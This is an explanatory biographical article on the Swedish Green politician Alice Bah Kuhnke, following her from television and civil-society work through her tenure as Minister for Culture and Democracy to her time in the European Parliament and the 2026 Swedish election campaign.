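# Alice Bah Kuhnke: from Swedish culture minister to Green member of the European Parliament

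## Who is Alice Bah Kuhnke, and what did she do before politics?

Alice Bah Kuhnke (born 21 December 1971) is a Swedish politician in Miljöpartiet, the Swedish Green Party. She was Minister for Culture and Democracy from 2014 to 2019, according to Government Offices of Sweden's *Alice Bah Kuhnke* (2022). Since July 2019 she has been a member of the European Parliament, which officially lists her as Alice Kuhnke. She is a vice-president of the Greens/EFA group, which joins Green parties with the regionalist European Free Alliance, according to the group's *Alice Kuhnke* (2025). She had never held a political post before she became a minister at 42. She had worked in television, fair trade, corporate charity, a think tank and an engineering firm, and had run a government agency for about a year.

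### Television

Bah Kuhnke grew up in Horda, a small village in southern Sweden with three active free churches and societies for handicrafts, scouting and sport. In *Alice Bah Kuhnke*, an interview in SKF Evolution, the magazine of the bearing manufacturer SKF, she traced her habit of joining things to Horda, where that was what people did. She also said growing up there left her unafraid of the spotlight, perhaps because she was the only person in the village with dark skin and had always lived among people who knew who she was. In the late 1980s she was one of Sweden's best female sprinters.

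Her first television job was on Disney Club, a children's programme on the public broadcaster SVT. She is usually said to have started in 1992, the year given in Nordisk Film & TV Fond's *Former TV4 host becomes Swedish culture minister*, but according to SKF Evolution she was 19, which would make it 1991. From 1998 to 1999 she had her own talk show, "Alice Bah", on the commercial channel TV4, where she also worked on the current-affairs programme Kalla fakta. She spent about ten years in television as a presenter and investigative journalist.

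In 1994, in her first known political campaign, she supported Swedish membership of the European Union. The Yes side won the referendum that November with just over 52 per cent of the vote. Miljöpartiet, the party she would later represent, was on the No side.

On 16 January 2001 she hosted Artister mot nazister ("Artists against Nazis"), a concert at the Globe Arena in Stockholm against Nazism, racism and xenophobia. TV4 televised it and Swedish Radio carried it live. She and the presenter Mark Levengood gave the introduction, which is on the double album that came out about a week later. Some of the artists then set up a foundation with the same name.

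She left television to study political science. EveryPolitician, a database that takes most of its data from Wikidata, lists her as earning a bachelor's degree from Stockholm University in 2005. If that year is right, she finished the degree after starting her next job.

### Rättvisemärkt, Skandia and Sektor3

That job was secretary-general of Rättvisemärkt, the Swedish fair-trade label, from 2004. Fourteen organisations, including the Church of Sweden, Save the Children and the trade union confederation LO, had founded the association behind the label in October 1996. They modelled it on Max Havelaar, a Dutch label created to get Mexican coffee growers a better price. Companies can put the mark on coffee, bananas and other goods that meet international criteria, and growers receive a minimum price and a premium in return. The association campaigns to persuade shops to stock the goods and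 shoppers to buy them. It has been called Fairtrade Sverige since 2010.

Bah Kuhnke arrived at the Swedish Fairtrade label just after a financial rescue. According to Fairtrade Sverige's anniversary booklet, *30 år av engagemang för en schysstare världshandel*, the label had several financially shaky years up to 2003 while its member organisations cut their support. LO and the Church of Sweden then put in money and became owners of the company that handled the commercial side. The booklet credits Bah Kuhnke, together with staff and volunteer "ambassadors", with getting more people involved across the country, but gives no figures for this. Its figures for the premium paid to growers start in 2008, so her effect on trade is hard to judge.

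In those years the label adopted the international version of the certification mark but kept its Swedish name, and Malmö became Sweden's first Fairtrade City. In 2007 the label ran Fairtrade Fokus, its first large nationwide campaign in grocery shops, to reach people who were not already committed supporters. It is unclear how much of this was Bah Kuhnke's idea, and she may have left before the campaign began.

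It is unclear when she left Rättvisemärkt because accounts of the next two years conflict. According to SKF Evolution, she stayed until November 2008, and her time at the insurance company Skandia seems to have come before that job. In other accounts she left in 2007, which would leave a gap of about a year for the Skandia job. At Skandia she headed Idéer för livet ("Ideas for Life"), the company's philanthropic fund, which supports projects for children and young people. Profiles of her mention the post but include almost nothing about what she did there.

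Bah Kuhnke helped to found Sektor3, a think tank for civil society, and led it from its start in November 2008 on behalf of 30 member organisations. Civil society here means the groups that people join by choice, from football clubs and drama societies to congregations and cooperatives. Sweden then had about nine million inhabitants, who held 32 million memberships in 160,000 organisations. Bah Kuhnke thought that few people realised how much this mattered. She said that when Sektor3 sent a questionnaire to senior political officials, all of them praised the work of associations, but none had a political strategy that involved these groups.

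She also warned the associations, most of which relied partly on state grants, that she expected that money to disappear. She thought the welfare system would not be enough to guarantee good schools or health care for everyone, which would leave more for voluntary groups to do. They would need other income, and companies were one possible source. Several countries gave companies a tax break on charitable donations, and there were proposals for Sweden to do the same.

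She stopped short of backing the tax break in the interview. She complained that the study parliament had ordered covered only the cost to the state budget, and she wanted to know who would benefit and how the change would affect democracy. Sektor3's first research project compared eight countries that already had such a rule, and the think tank presented the results at Almedalen, the political week held each summer on the island of Gotland. She also argued that civil society needed scrutiny, which had to start within the associations themselves: "Even if many things in civil society are good, everything isn't." She led Sektor3 for less than a year.

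### ÅF and the unpaid posts

On 1 September 2009 Bah Kuhnke became vice-president for sustainability and corporate social responsibility at ÅF, a technical consulting company with about 4,000 employees. It was her first senior post in a company's main business rather than its charity. She stayed until 2013, longer than in any other job since leaving television. There is little public evidence of what she changed there.

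Her opinions from those years are better known. In 2011 she was a guest on "Sommar", a Swedish Radio series in which a well-known person presents a programme of talk and music. She spent part of it on climate change, saying that the earth had to feed more and more people while global warming turned fertile land into desert or submerged it. She also said that Fredrik Reinfeldt, the centre-right prime minister at the time, knew very well how great the necessary changes were. The same year she joined the board of Doberman, a small internet design firm.

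Alongside her jobs, she sat in the Church of Sweden's synod, its elected national assembly, from 2006 to 2010. She was also a board member of the Royal Dramatic Theatre, Sweden's national stage, and vice-president of YMCA-YWCA Sweden. By 2013 she therefore knew the associations from serving in them as well as from her work at Sektor3. Her next job was at the state body that gave many of them their grants.

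### Director-general of a state agency

Swedish ministries are small, and agencies outside them do most of the state's administrative work. An agency answers to the government as a whole rather than to a single minister. The constitution also bars ministers and parliament from deciding how an agency applies the law in a particular case. A minister can therefore propose the rules and budget for a grant scheme, but cannot tell the agency whether to fund a particular youth club.

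The government steers in other ways. It appoints the agency's head, the director-general. It sets the agency's permanent tasks in an ordinance called an instruction, sends it a yearly appropriation letter with money and further tasks, and can add single assignments at any time. In one such assignment, Regeringen's *Ändring av uppdrag till Ungdomsstyrelsen om utvärdering av verksamheter med yrkesinriktat mentorskap*, the government gave Bah Kuhnke's agency until 31 October 2014 to evaluate job-related mentoring for newly arrived immigrants, and capped the payment at SEK 450,000.

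Reinfeldt's government appointed her director-general of Ungdomsstyrelsen, the national youth board. Utbildningsdepartementet's *Ärendeförteckning II* (2013), the education ministry's agenda for the cabinet meeting of 23 May 2013, lists the post as its first item, and the press named her as the new head the same day. She took over in September 2013, according to Aftonbladet's *Alice Bah Kuhnke new Culture* (2014).

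The agency she led changed its name while she was there, from Ungdomsstyrelsen to Myndigheten för ungdoms- och civilsamhällesfrågor (MUCF), the Agency for Youth and Civil Society. The new name applied from 1 April 2014, the date in Svensk författningssamling's *Förordning om ändring i förordningen (2011:1508) om statsbidrag för verksamhet mot våldsbejakande* (2014), an ordinance that replaces the old name with the new one in the rules for a grant scheme. According to MUCF's annual report, *Årsredovisning 2014* (2015), the government changed the name to make the agency's broader remit clear.

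The idea predated her appointment. The agency had been due to take on support for civil society since the budget bill of September 2011. In the 2012/13 parliamentary session, Anna Steele, a Liberal member of parliament, asked for the agency's name to reflect that role in a motion titled *Namnbyte på Ungdomsstyrelsen till Myndigheten för civilsamhället*.

The agency had four areas of work. In youth policy it collected knowledge about the lives of people aged 13 to 25, encouraged other state agencies to take them into account and helped municipalities, which do most of the practical work. It gathered and spread knowledge about civil society. It paid out state grants to associations. And it was the national office for the EU's youth programmes. The running costs, from the two annual reports, were as follows:

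| SEK million | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth policy | 36.2 | 47.7 | 51.6 |
| Support to organisations | 15.8 | 16.0 | 14.3 |
| EU programmes | 13.9 | 14.3 | 12.4 |
| Civil society | 3.8 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Total | 69.7 | 83.0 | 83.8 |

The large rise came in 2013, mostly before Bah Kuhnke started, and much of it went to a project on young people who neither worked nor studied. The agency's new name included civil society, but civil society accounted for only about 7 per cent of the running costs in 2014.

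In 2014 the agency approved 315 of 367 applications for organisation grants, worth SEK 258.4 million, and 134 of 377 for project grants, worth SEK 69.4 million. Together, these grants came to almost four times what the agency spent on its own work. It also distributed a little over €3.4 million from the EU's Erasmus+ programme. It had 70 employees at the end of the year.

Bah Kuhnke set out her plans in the foreword to the annual report that Ungdomsstyrelsen (2014) published in February 2014. She wrote that there was no sharp line between youth policy and civil society policy, and that her priority was to make both visible in the agency's organisation. She also expected international work to become a larger part of the agency's activities. She called a vigorous civil society a precondition for democracy and said public bodies had to get better at supporting and working with it.

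The same year, the agency simplified its structure into four departments and put all grant handling in one of them. This fits the priority in her foreword, though Eva Theisz, the acting director-general who signed the next annual report, did not say whose idea the reorganisation was. In 2014 the agency also opened CivSam.se, a website for research on civil society, and published a handbook on preventing violence among children and young people.

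Sweden held both a European and a national election in 2014, and the government had asked the agency to encourage young people to vote. Bah Kuhnke promoted mittval2014, an app meant to show them that members of the European Parliament do not all vote the same way. She said it would take many tools to get young people involved in questions that affected their lives.

The goals of youth policy also changed during her time, but politicians made that change. In Regeringen's *Med fokus på unga* (2014), a bill of 13 March, Reinfeldt's government proposed that all young people should have good living conditions, power to shape their own lives and influence over how society develops. Parliament adopted the new policy that year, the first in a decade. It is unclear whether the agency itself made a difference to young people's lives. Ungdomsstyrelsen said in its report for 2013 that it did not assess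 whether it had met its goals, because the government had set none it could measure, and MUCF repeated this a year later.

### Joining Miljöpartiet

Bah Kuhnke left the director-general's post after about thirteen months at the agency, when she became a minister on 3 October 2014. Nordisk Film & TV Fond and Swedish Radio's *Alice Bah Kuhnke was a big surprise* (2014) both report that she had joined Miljöpartiet three days earlier, which would be about 30 September. Press reports at the time mentioned only one earlier party membership, in the youth league of the Moderates, Reinfeldt's party.

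She told Swedish Radio that she had been very close to Miljöpartiet for ten years, and that they had discussed membership and a role for her for much of that time. By her account, the contacts began around the time she went to Rättvisemärkt. Few people outside the party seem to have known about them. Ulf Bjereld, a political scientist, told Aftonbladet that her appointment was the biggest surprise in the new government.

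## What did she do as Minister for Culture and Democracy?

Stefan Löfven, the leader of the Social Democrats, appointed Bah Kuhnke on 3 October 2014 to a coalition government of his party and Miljöpartiet. The government had 23 ministers besides Löfven, according to *Alice Bah Kuhnke new head of the Ministry of Culture* (2014), a notice from IFACCA, the international federation of arts councils. Bah Kuhnke held the post until 21 January 2019.

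Her appointment was such a surprise because she was so new to party politics. She had only just joined Miljöpartiet and had no votes or speeches in parliament to judge her by. Her lack of a seat was not unusual in itself, since Swedish ministers do not need one and prime ministers often appoint people from outside parliament.

Her post combined culture and democracy, which had belonged to different ministers under Reinfeldt. Lena Adelsohn Liljeroth had been culture minister, while Birgitta Ohlsson had been responsible for democracy and EU affairs. *Alice Bah Kuhnke, Minister for Culture and Democracy*, a page from MTM, the state agency for accessible media, lists her responsibilities as culture, media, democracy, human rights within Sweden and the national minorities.

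The Swedish government makes decisions collectively, so a bill she signed was government policy that she had prepared and had to defend. Several of her budget items also depended on agreements with the Left Party, which was outside the coalition.

Her culture budget for 2016 was SEK 359 million larger than the 2015 budget, and she said the increase matched what the previous government had added over three years. A critic who watched her present it wrote in Svenska Dagbladet's *Free culture do not always reach multi* (2015) that the sceptical culture journalists in the audience gave no standing ovations, but some nodded encouragingly.

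### Free entry to state museums

The best-known reform of her time in office, free entry to state museums, revived an earlier Social Democrat policy. A Social Democrat government had made 19 state museums free in 2005 and 2006, but the centre-right government that followed brought back the charges. In September 2014, shortly before the election, the Social Democrats promised to try again and put the cost at SEK 80 million, according to *Fri entré till statliga museer* (2019), a review by Riksrevisionen, the National Audit Office. The new government proposed the reform for 2015, but parliament passed the opposition's budget instead. The government included it in the 2016 budget after a deal with the Left Party. It argued that equal access to the shared cultural heritage should count as a democratic right, according to IFACCA's *Free admission to certain state museums* (2015).

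From 1 February 2016 adults no longer paid to see the permanent exhibitions at 18 state museums. The museums could still charge for some temporary exhibitions, and visitors under 19 already got in free. In return the state gave the museums SEK 80 million a year. Bah Kuhnke's ministry tried seven ways of dividing the money before it chose one based mostly on each museum's past ticket income.

Olof Lavesson, an opposition member of parliament for the Moderates, doubted the sum and asked how it had been calculated. His question, Riksdagen's *Regeringens finansiering av fri entré*, quotes Bah Kuhnke as telling SVT that the museums had estimated the cost at SEK 80 million, and adds that other studies put it much higher. On 23 September, Bah Kuhnke (2015) answered that the figure was based on the museums' reported ticket income and on what their managers had told the ministry.

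The auditors later reviewed the ministry's papers and could not see how it had arrived at 80 million. They concluded that the sum came first and the ministry then designed a reform to fit it. This weakens her answer, although the auditors thought the compensation was initially reasonable, and the ministry told them that the museums had broadly accepted it.

Thirteen of the 18 museums were in Stockholm, and another question concerned what the rest of the country would get. On 17 February Bah Kuhnke (2016) replied that state museums could reach more people by working with regional ones. She added that many regional museums were already free and that the regions decided for themselves whether to charge. A week later, in another written answer, she pointed out that the government had also changed the museum agencies' instructions, so that each agency now had to work to make its activities a concern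 of everyone. In an opinion piece that April, she wrote that scrapping the charge would not be enough to attract new visitors and that the museums also had to work to attract them.

Kulturanalys, the state agency that evaluates cultural policy, found in *Fri entré till museer* (2023) that the free-entry reform led to about a million more visits to the exhibitions. It found little sign of a broader audience. The share of Swedes who went to a museum at least once a year did not rise, even in Stockholm. In Stockholm, the clearest increase was among people who went at least once a quarter, so the extra visits probably came mostly from people who already liked museums. The share of visits by people unused to museums did not grow either.

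An earlier trial had a similar result. In 2002 the Swedish History Museum stopped charging for entry for four and a half months and its visitor numbers rose by 150 per cent, but people who rarely went to museums increased their visits only about as much as everyone else.

Riksrevisionen thought the museums had carried out the reform well but found its aims unclear. One museum director thought the purpose was to give as many people as possible access to the shared cultural heritage. Two others said the museums arguably met the goal as soon as they stopped charging, but complained that it was unclear what free entry was meant to achieve. More visitors also meant more spending on hosts, cleaning and security, and the museums had few ways to earn that money back. By 2019 four of the eight museum agencies were asking for extra funds.

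Free entry for adults ended on 1 January 2023. Ulf Kristersson's centre-right government abolished it in a budget that cut culture spending by about 10 per cent, according to Finestre sull'Arte's *Sweden, government abolishes free admission to museums*. Parisa Liljestrand, the culture minister, said most of the cut came from winding down pandemic support.

Kulturanalys' *Ett år utan fri entré* (2024) reports that visits to the museums that began charging again fell by 21 per cent in the first year. The median ticket cost SEK 140. Medelhavsmuseet, the museum of Mediterranean antiquities, lost almost half its visits, and only one of the 13 museums with comparable figures had an increase. Visits to museums outside the reform rose by 14 per cent in the same year, but the Vasa Museum accounted for about three quarters of that rise. Free entry for young people has lasted, and an ordinance from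 June 2026, Svensk författningssamling's *SFS 2026:1467* (2026), still requires one state museum agency to let everyone under 19 into all its exhibitions free.

### The dispute over the world culture museums

Seven months after free entry began, Bah Kuhnke faced a much harsher argument over Statens museer för världskultur, the agency that runs three museums in Stockholm (the Museum of Far Eastern Antiquities, the Museum of Ethnography and Medelhavsmuseet) and the Museum of World Culture in Gothenburg.

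On 8 September 2016 Ola Wong, a journalist who specialised in China, published an article in Svenska Dagbladet under a headline saying that the government was turning museums into propaganda centres. He accused Ann Follin, the head of the agency, of running it on direct orders from the culture minister. In *Debatter och verkligheter*, Gustavsson summarises the charge against Bah Kuhnke as using government power to make state museums a platform for her own politics. The exchange went on so long that people in Sweden came to call it "the museum debate".

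Ohlsson, her predecessor as democracy minister, took the matter to parliament. Her written question, Riksdagen's *Politiseringen av Östasiatiska museet, Etnografiska museet, Medelhavsmuseet och Världskulturmuseet*, concerned a new plan under which the four museums were to capture the younger generation's commitment and its wish to contribute to a better future. Ohlsson took this to mean that norm criticism (questioning what a society treats as normal), sustainability and identity politics would shape the museums' work. She agreed with the minister that democracy, environmental awareness and gender equality were central values, but objected to politicising the museums.

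On 11 October Bah Kuhnke (2016) replied that she welcomed the debate. She blamed much of the worry on misunderstandings, which she traced to Sweden's lack of a clear and coherent policy for cultural heritage. She promised a bill whose guiding principle would be to free museums from political decisions about how to interpret history or design exhibitions. She called this independence crucial to the public's trust in museums.

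Her answer was clear on the principle but did not settle what counts as steering. Swedish governments may set the broad tasks of their agencies, and hers had openly done so that year by telling the museums to be relevant to everyone. Wong alleged direct orders, which would go much further. But a museum director who wants to please the ministry may follow its wishes without being ordered to, and a rule against interference would do little to prevent that.

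The agency had also drawn up several options for its future, all of which meant less floor space. On 8 November Bah Kuhnke (2016) told parliament that the agency wanted to free up money for its work and that none of the options was a proposal to close down existing museum activities. She added that agencies normally choose their own premises.

Both questions have persisted. More than eight years later, Friberg von Sydow's *The Debate Regarding the Swedish Museum of Far Eastern Antiquities* (2025) examined the argument over politics and the purpose of a museum. In 2026 the agency announced that it would give up the leases of two of the museums, the Museum of Far Eastern Antiquities and Medelhavsmuseet. This time a Green member of parliament, Mats Berglund, asked the government to protect the museums. In its reply, *Verksamheten vid Statens museer för världskultur* (2026), Kulturdepartementet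 acknowledged the worry and said that the agency had long had trouble with its premises.

### The Museum Act

The promised bill, Regeringen's *Kulturarvspolitik* (2017), reached parliament on 23 February 2017. It contained Sweden's first general law on museums, which covers state, regional and municipal museums and any others where public bodies appoint more than half the board. The central rule, section 5, requires the state, region or municipality that owns a museum to ensure that the museum itself has the deciding influence over the content of its work. Swedes call this keeping politics "at arm's length". Other sections require exhibitions to be based on knowledge, many-sided, open, and accessible to all.

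The bill also updated the rules on taking cultural objects out of the country, gave the National Heritage Board responsibility for museum matters and set out a new grant for voluntary heritage work.

The four centre-right parties accepted the foundations of the bill. In their joint motion, *med anledning av prop. 2016/17:116 Kulturarvspolitik*, Lavesson welcomed that the government had built on the parties' earlier policy. But they wanted the bill to go further and thought it was too centralist and not clear enough. The nationalist Sweden Democrats wanted parliament to reject the whole bill.

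In May 2017 parliament's culture committee recommended the law and moved its start from 1 July to 1 August. According to its *Kulturarvsfrågor*, the committee also proposed six formal requests to the government, including one to respect the distinctive character of each museum and its collections. The two governing parties opposed that request. The committee rejected Liberal and Sweden Democrat motions aimed specifically at the world culture museums.

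The fullest test of section 5 is a survey of 104 museum heads in Sveriges Museer's *Armlängds avstånd* (2021), by the national museum association. It found:

| Question to museum heads | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Have politicians or officials ever tried to influence your content? | 22.6% | 70.8% |
| Have you had to cite the Act to defend an exhibition? | 11.3% | 81.1% |
| Is section 5 important for keeping museums free of political control? | 85.8% | 4.7% |
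| Do politicians and officials know the Act and their role under it? | 34% | 50% |

The remaining respondents said the question did not apply to them. Some wrote that attempts at influence had become rarer since the law, but the association has no survey from before 2017 to compare with, and it has an interest in a strong law. Others noted that regions and municipalities faced no penalty for breaking the rule.

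State museums had fewer complaints than regional and municipal ones. Politicians usually sit on the boards of regional and municipal museums, and over a third of the heads there had met attempts at influence. In 2020, for example, the local chairman of the Sweden Democrats in Norrköping reported the city museum to the police over a press cutting in an exhibition. The Act grew out of a quarrel about a minister, but it seems to have mattered most for these regional and municipal museums.

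### Democracy, minorities and culture outside the big cities

Much of her democracy work consisted of plans and grants. In April 2016 the government set aside SEK 44 million to counter polarisation, racism and violent extremism, again after a deal with the Left Party. Bah Kuhnke said in the Ministry of Culture's *The Government is investing in a Sweden that keeps together* (2016) that civil society and libraries had a key role in creating places where people could meet. She had made a similar argument at Sektor3 and at the youth agency. The government adopted a national plan against racism later that year and a democracy strategy in 2018.

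In August 2018 she presented three "democracy ambassadors", Lena Posner Körösi, Rosaline Marbinah and Emma Frans. They and Peter Örn, who led the government committee Demokratin 100 år, were to build cooperation across society before Swedish democracy turned 100 in 2021.

The changes strengthened the rights of the national minorities. Bah Kuhnke (2019), in *Nu stärks rättigheter för Sveriges minoriteter*, lists these groups as the Sami, Roma, Jews, Sweden Finns and Tornedalians. From 1 January 2019, every municipality had to adopt goals for its minority policy and ask parents whether they wanted a preschool place in a minority language. The right to preschool and elderly care in these languages also covered more of the service than before. According to Kulturdepartementet's *Nya lagar och förordningar stärker minoritetspolitiken* (2018), five more municipalities, including Stockholm, joined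 the areas where people can use Finnish, Sami or Meänkieli, the Tornedalians' language, with the authorities. These municipalities receive a state grant based on their population.

On the same day, an individual fee replaced the television licence, a flat charge that households with a set had paid for public radio and television. The fee is one per cent of taxable income, up to a ceiling, and the tax authority collects it. Media policy was part of her portfolio, but the reform came from the whole government and had support from other parties.

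Her slogan for culture policy was "more culture to more people". The largest programme of this kind, Äga rum, put SEK 130 million into culture in disadvantaged areas between 2016 and 2018. The figure comes from *Kulturpolitiskt resultat 2018* (2018), Miljöpartiet's list of its own achievements, which is a reasonable source for the spending but not for its effects.

In 2018 she also presented a policy for culture schools, where municipalities offer children lessons in music and other arts. In IFACCA's *Bah Kuhnke* (2018), she calls it the first coherent policy for these schools. That spring the government proposed another SEK 10 million for children's culture, according to the Government of Sweden.

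Some of her initiatives came too late for her to finish. On 30 August 2018, ten days before the general election, her ministry announced three at once:

- An inquiry into tougher sanctions for employers who ignore their duty to prevent discrimination and harassment. She said the #metoo protests had shown that the law needed tightening.
- A pilot scheme for culture in the most thinly populated parts of the country, to run in 2019 and 2020.
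- An inquiry into the rents that five national institutions pay for their state-owned buildings, which she launched with Per Bolund, the minister for financial markets. One of the five was the Royal Dramatic Theatre, on whose board she had once sat.

She said the long-drawn-out rent question was finally nearing its end. Seven years later, in September 2025, Liljestrand (2025) promised in *Kulturdepartementets delar av regeringens budgetproposition 2026* to abolish the old rent model.

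### Departure

Bah Kuhnke left the government on 21 January 2019 to lead her party's list in the European election. Amanda Lind, the Green party secretary, succeeded her the same day and took on sport as well as culture and democracy. Lind inherited the two unfinished inquiries, which were due to report that autumn.

Lind kept the two main museum reforms. The government raised the yearly compensation for free entry from SEK 80 million to 90 million from 2020. Lind's change to the Museum Act, in Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i museilagen (2017:563)* (2019), replaced the old term for county councils with "regions". Free entry was still in place when Lind left office in November 2021, as Miljöpartiet left the government.

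## How did she reach the European Parliament, and what has she done in her group and party?

Bah Kuhnke left the government to head Miljöpartiet's list for the May 2019 European election. She stepped down on 21 January that year, the day Löfven presented his second government.

Before entering the European Parliament, Bah Kuhnke had campaigned for EU membership in 1994 and, from 2016, while she was a minister, represented Miljöpartiet in the European Green Party, the federation of Europe's national Green parties. Her party had come closer to her view in 2008, when, after a vote among its members, it dropped its demand that Sweden leave the EU.

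Miljöpartiet also needed a good result. In the national election of September 2018 it had won 4.4 per cent of the vote, just above the 4 per cent a party needs to enter the Swedish parliament. It usually does better in European elections, and Bah Kuhnke was a candidate many voters knew from television as well as from the government.

### The elections of 2019 and 2024

Sweden is a single constituency in European elections, and the parties share its seats in proportion to their votes. Voters pick a party and can also tick one name on its list. A candidate ticked by at least 5 per cent of the party's voters can overtake those listed higher. In a party that expects to win several seats, the candidate listed first is nearly guaranteed one.

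| Miljöpartiet in European elections | 2014 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the vote | 15.4% | 11.5% | 13.9% |
| Seats | 4 | 2, then 3 after Brexit | 3 |
| Sweden's total seats | 20 | 20, then 21 after Brexit | 21 |

The 2019 result was well below the party's share five years earlier, but more than twice its share in the national election eight months before. The two seats went to Bah Kuhnke and Pär Holmgren, a former television meteorologist. When the United Kingdom left the EU in early 2020, Sweden received one of the British seats, which went to Jakop Dalunde, also of Miljöpartiet.

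Bah Kuhnke headed the list again in June 2024. Miljöpartiet came third, ahead of the Sweden Democrats, and kept its three seats. Holmgren was re-elected, and the third seat went to Isabella Lövin, a former party leader and environment minister.

When Bah Kuhnke began her second term, her party had grown stronger in Sweden, against the trend in Europe. The Greens/EFA group had 75 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) after the 2019 election, but only 53 when the new Parliament first met in July 2024.

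### Vice-president of Greens/EFA

Parliament does most of its work through political groups, which bring together MEPs with similar politics from different countries. A group needs at least 23 members from at least seven countries. Larger groups get more speaking time, money and committee seats, and more chances to draft Parliament's position on a law. Each group tries to agree on how to vote, but it cannot force its members to vote that way.

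Greens/EFA has two co-presidents. They represent it in the Conference of Presidents, where the group leaders and the President of Parliament settle the agenda. The vice-presidents (or vice-chairs) belong to the bureau, the group's small leadership team. They help the co-presidents run the group and can stand in for them.

Bah Kuhnke's post comes from her own group and is a different job from vice-president of Parliament. Parliament has 14 vice-presidents, who take turns chairing its sittings, and all MEPs can vote to elect them. One of them, Tilly Metz, a Green from Luxembourg, won her post with 423 votes in November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Greens MEP secures vice-president role with majority in EU Parliament* (2026).

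The Greens/EFA group first elected Bah Kuhnke as a vice-president in June 2019, before she had taken her seat. She was one of seven vice-presidents, and the co-presidents were Ska Keller and Philippe Lamberts. Two of the other vice-presidents, Terry Reintke and Bas Eickhout, later became co-presidents, and another, Ernest Urtasun, left to become Spain's culture minister.

Sources disagree about whether she has been a vice-chair of the Greens/EFA group without a break. Parltrack, a database of MEPs' activities, lists her as vice-chair from July 2019 to July 2024, then as a member of the bureau until 12 November 2024, and as vice-chair again from 13 November. But on 25 June 2024 the group elected her as one of six vice-presidents for the new term, according to its announcement that day and Agence Europe's *Greens/EFA group elect Vice-Presidents and Treasurer* (2024).

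The two descriptions probably differ only in wording, since a vice-president is also a member of the bureau. The group chooses its own vice-presidents, and she was the only one of the seven from 2019 whom it re-elected to the post in 2024. This suggests that her colleagues valued her, although it does not show how much influence she had over the group's decisions.

### Candidate for President of Parliament

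In January 2022 Bah Kuhnke stood for President of the European Parliament. The President chairs its main debates, represents it to the other EU institutions and serves for two and a half years, half a parliamentary term. No Green or Swede had held the post. Greens/EFA presented her as its candidate in a video on 13 January, two days after the death of the sitting President, the Italian Social Democrat David Sassoli. His term had been about to end, and the election was already scheduled.

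She had almost no chance of winning. The three largest groups, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the Social Democrats and the liberal Renew Europe, had agreed to support Roberta Metsola, a Maltese EPP member. Together they had a clear majority. The Social Democrats fielded no candidate, and the conservative ECR group's candidate withdrew before the vote.

MEPs voted on 18 January. A candidate needed more than half of the valid votes, and Metsola got there in the first round:

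| Candidate | Group | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Roberta Metsola | European People's Party | 458 |
| Alice Bah Kuhnke | Greens/EFA | 101 |
| Sira Rego | The Left | 57 |

Greens/EFA had a little over 70 members at the time, so Bah Kuhnke must have won some votes from other groups. The ballot was secret, so it is impossible to know who cast them. Some may have come from Social Democrats who disliked the agreement or Metsola's opposition to abortion, which had troubled many MEPs on the left.

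Bah Kuhnke has won two of the annual MEP Awards given by The Parliament Magazine, which covers EU politics. She won the prize for environment and climate action in September 2022, and in 2024 she was one of twenty MEPs to receive a "Rising Star" award.

### The return vote of June 2026

On 17 June 2026 Parliament held its final vote on the Return Regulation, an EU law on sending back people who have no right to stay. The European Commission had proposed it in March 2025 to replace a 2008 directive. Under the Commission's proposal, one EU country could enforce a return decision made by another, authorities could detain people for longer, and governments could send people to "return hubs" outside the EU. Supporters wanted such changes because most people ordered to leave EU countries do not go. Greens and human rights organisations objected to the hubs and the longer detention.

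Parliament approved the law by a large majority. During the vote, several MEPs chanted "Send them out!", according to *Bah Kuhnke* (2026), an article in the left-wing Swedish daily Dagens ETC. Bah Kuhnke told the paper that several of those who shouted and shook their fists had also looked at her, and that she had never felt so unsafe.

### Called home for the Swedish election

A week after the vote, Dagens ETC's *Alice Bah Kuhnke* (2026) reported that Miljöpartiet had called her home from Brussels for the national election in September. It described her as the party's *vallokomotiv* ("election locomotive"), a well-known figure who attracts votes, and as a "shadow" *språkrör*. The party has two *språkrör* (spokespersons) instead of a single leader. The official ones were Daniel Helldén and Amanda Lind, who had succeeded Bah Kuhnke as culture minister.

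Her task was migration policy. She wanted to reverse its direction and was convinced that the Social Democrats could change their minds, though she said it would not be easy. She said she knew what Social Democrats cared deeply about. The headline quoted her as saying "We can even bring people home", presumably referring to people Sweden had already deported.

Miljöpartiet could not change migration policy without the Social Democrats, by far the largest party on its side of Swedish politics. Bah Kuhnke had sat in a Social Democrat-led government for more than four years, so she knew many of them well. But her experience there also gave reason to doubt that this would help. In November 2015, after a very large number of asylum seekers had arrived, that government announced much stricter rules, and Miljöpartiet stayed in the coalition. The Social Democrats have since moved further towards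 restricting migration.

The party also used another MEP in the campaign. In August it sent Holmgren on a climate debate tour with Emma Wiesner, a Centre Party MEP (Persson, 2026, *C och MP på gemensam klimatturné*). The two parties wanted to get the climate higher on the agenda.

In the election on 13 September, Miljöpartiet rose from 18 to 22 of the 349 seats in the Riksdag, the Swedish parliament, and gained ground in 250 of 290 municipalities, according to European Greens' *Sweden elections* (2026). A few days before the vote, the party passed 20,000 members, a record. These figures come from the party's own European federation, but they fit a wider pattern. Heinrich Böll Stiftung, the German Greens' foundation, reports in its review *2026* (2026) that Green parties gained across Northern Europe that year and mostly struggled in the south and east. Because other Green parties in the region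 also grew, it is hard to say how much Bah Kuhnke's campaigning helped.

She did not win a seat in the Riksdag in the 2026 election. Sveriges riksdag's *Invalda ledamöter efter valet 2026* (2026), the alphabetical list of elected members, does not include her under B or K. The list covers only the winners, so it is unclear whether she stood. If she had won, she would have had to choose between the two parliaments, because EU law bars members of the European Parliament from also sitting in a national parliament. Karin Karlsbro, a Liberal who entered the European Parliament in the same year as Bah Kuhnke, did win a seat in the Riksdag.

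The change in migration policy did not happen. After the election, the Social Democrats and their possible partners seemed to have a tiny lead over Ulf Kristersson's centre-right government, according to Euractiv's *Nach den Wahlen in Schweden ist die Zusammensetzung der Regierung noch offen* (2026). European Greens called for a "red-green" government. But on 4 December, almost twelve weeks after the election, Kristersson presented a new government to the Riksdag, according to Regeringskansliet's *Sveriges nya regering* (2026).

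The Centre Party, Miljöpartiet's partner on the climate tour, joined Kristersson's government. Land's *Här är alla ministrar i nya regeringen 2026* (2026) lists Centre politicians as ministers for business, the climate and rural affairs. Kristersson's party, the Moderates, kept the migration post, which went to Benjamin Dousa.

Kristersson brought up the continuing issue of *tonårsutvisningar*, "teenage deportations", in his statement to the Riksdag (Wester, 2026, *Tonårsutvisningar, Nato och bistånd i Kristerssons regeringsförklaring*). The term refers to the deportation of young people who grew up in Sweden on their parents' residence permits and can lose the right to stay when they turn 18.

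### Her present posts

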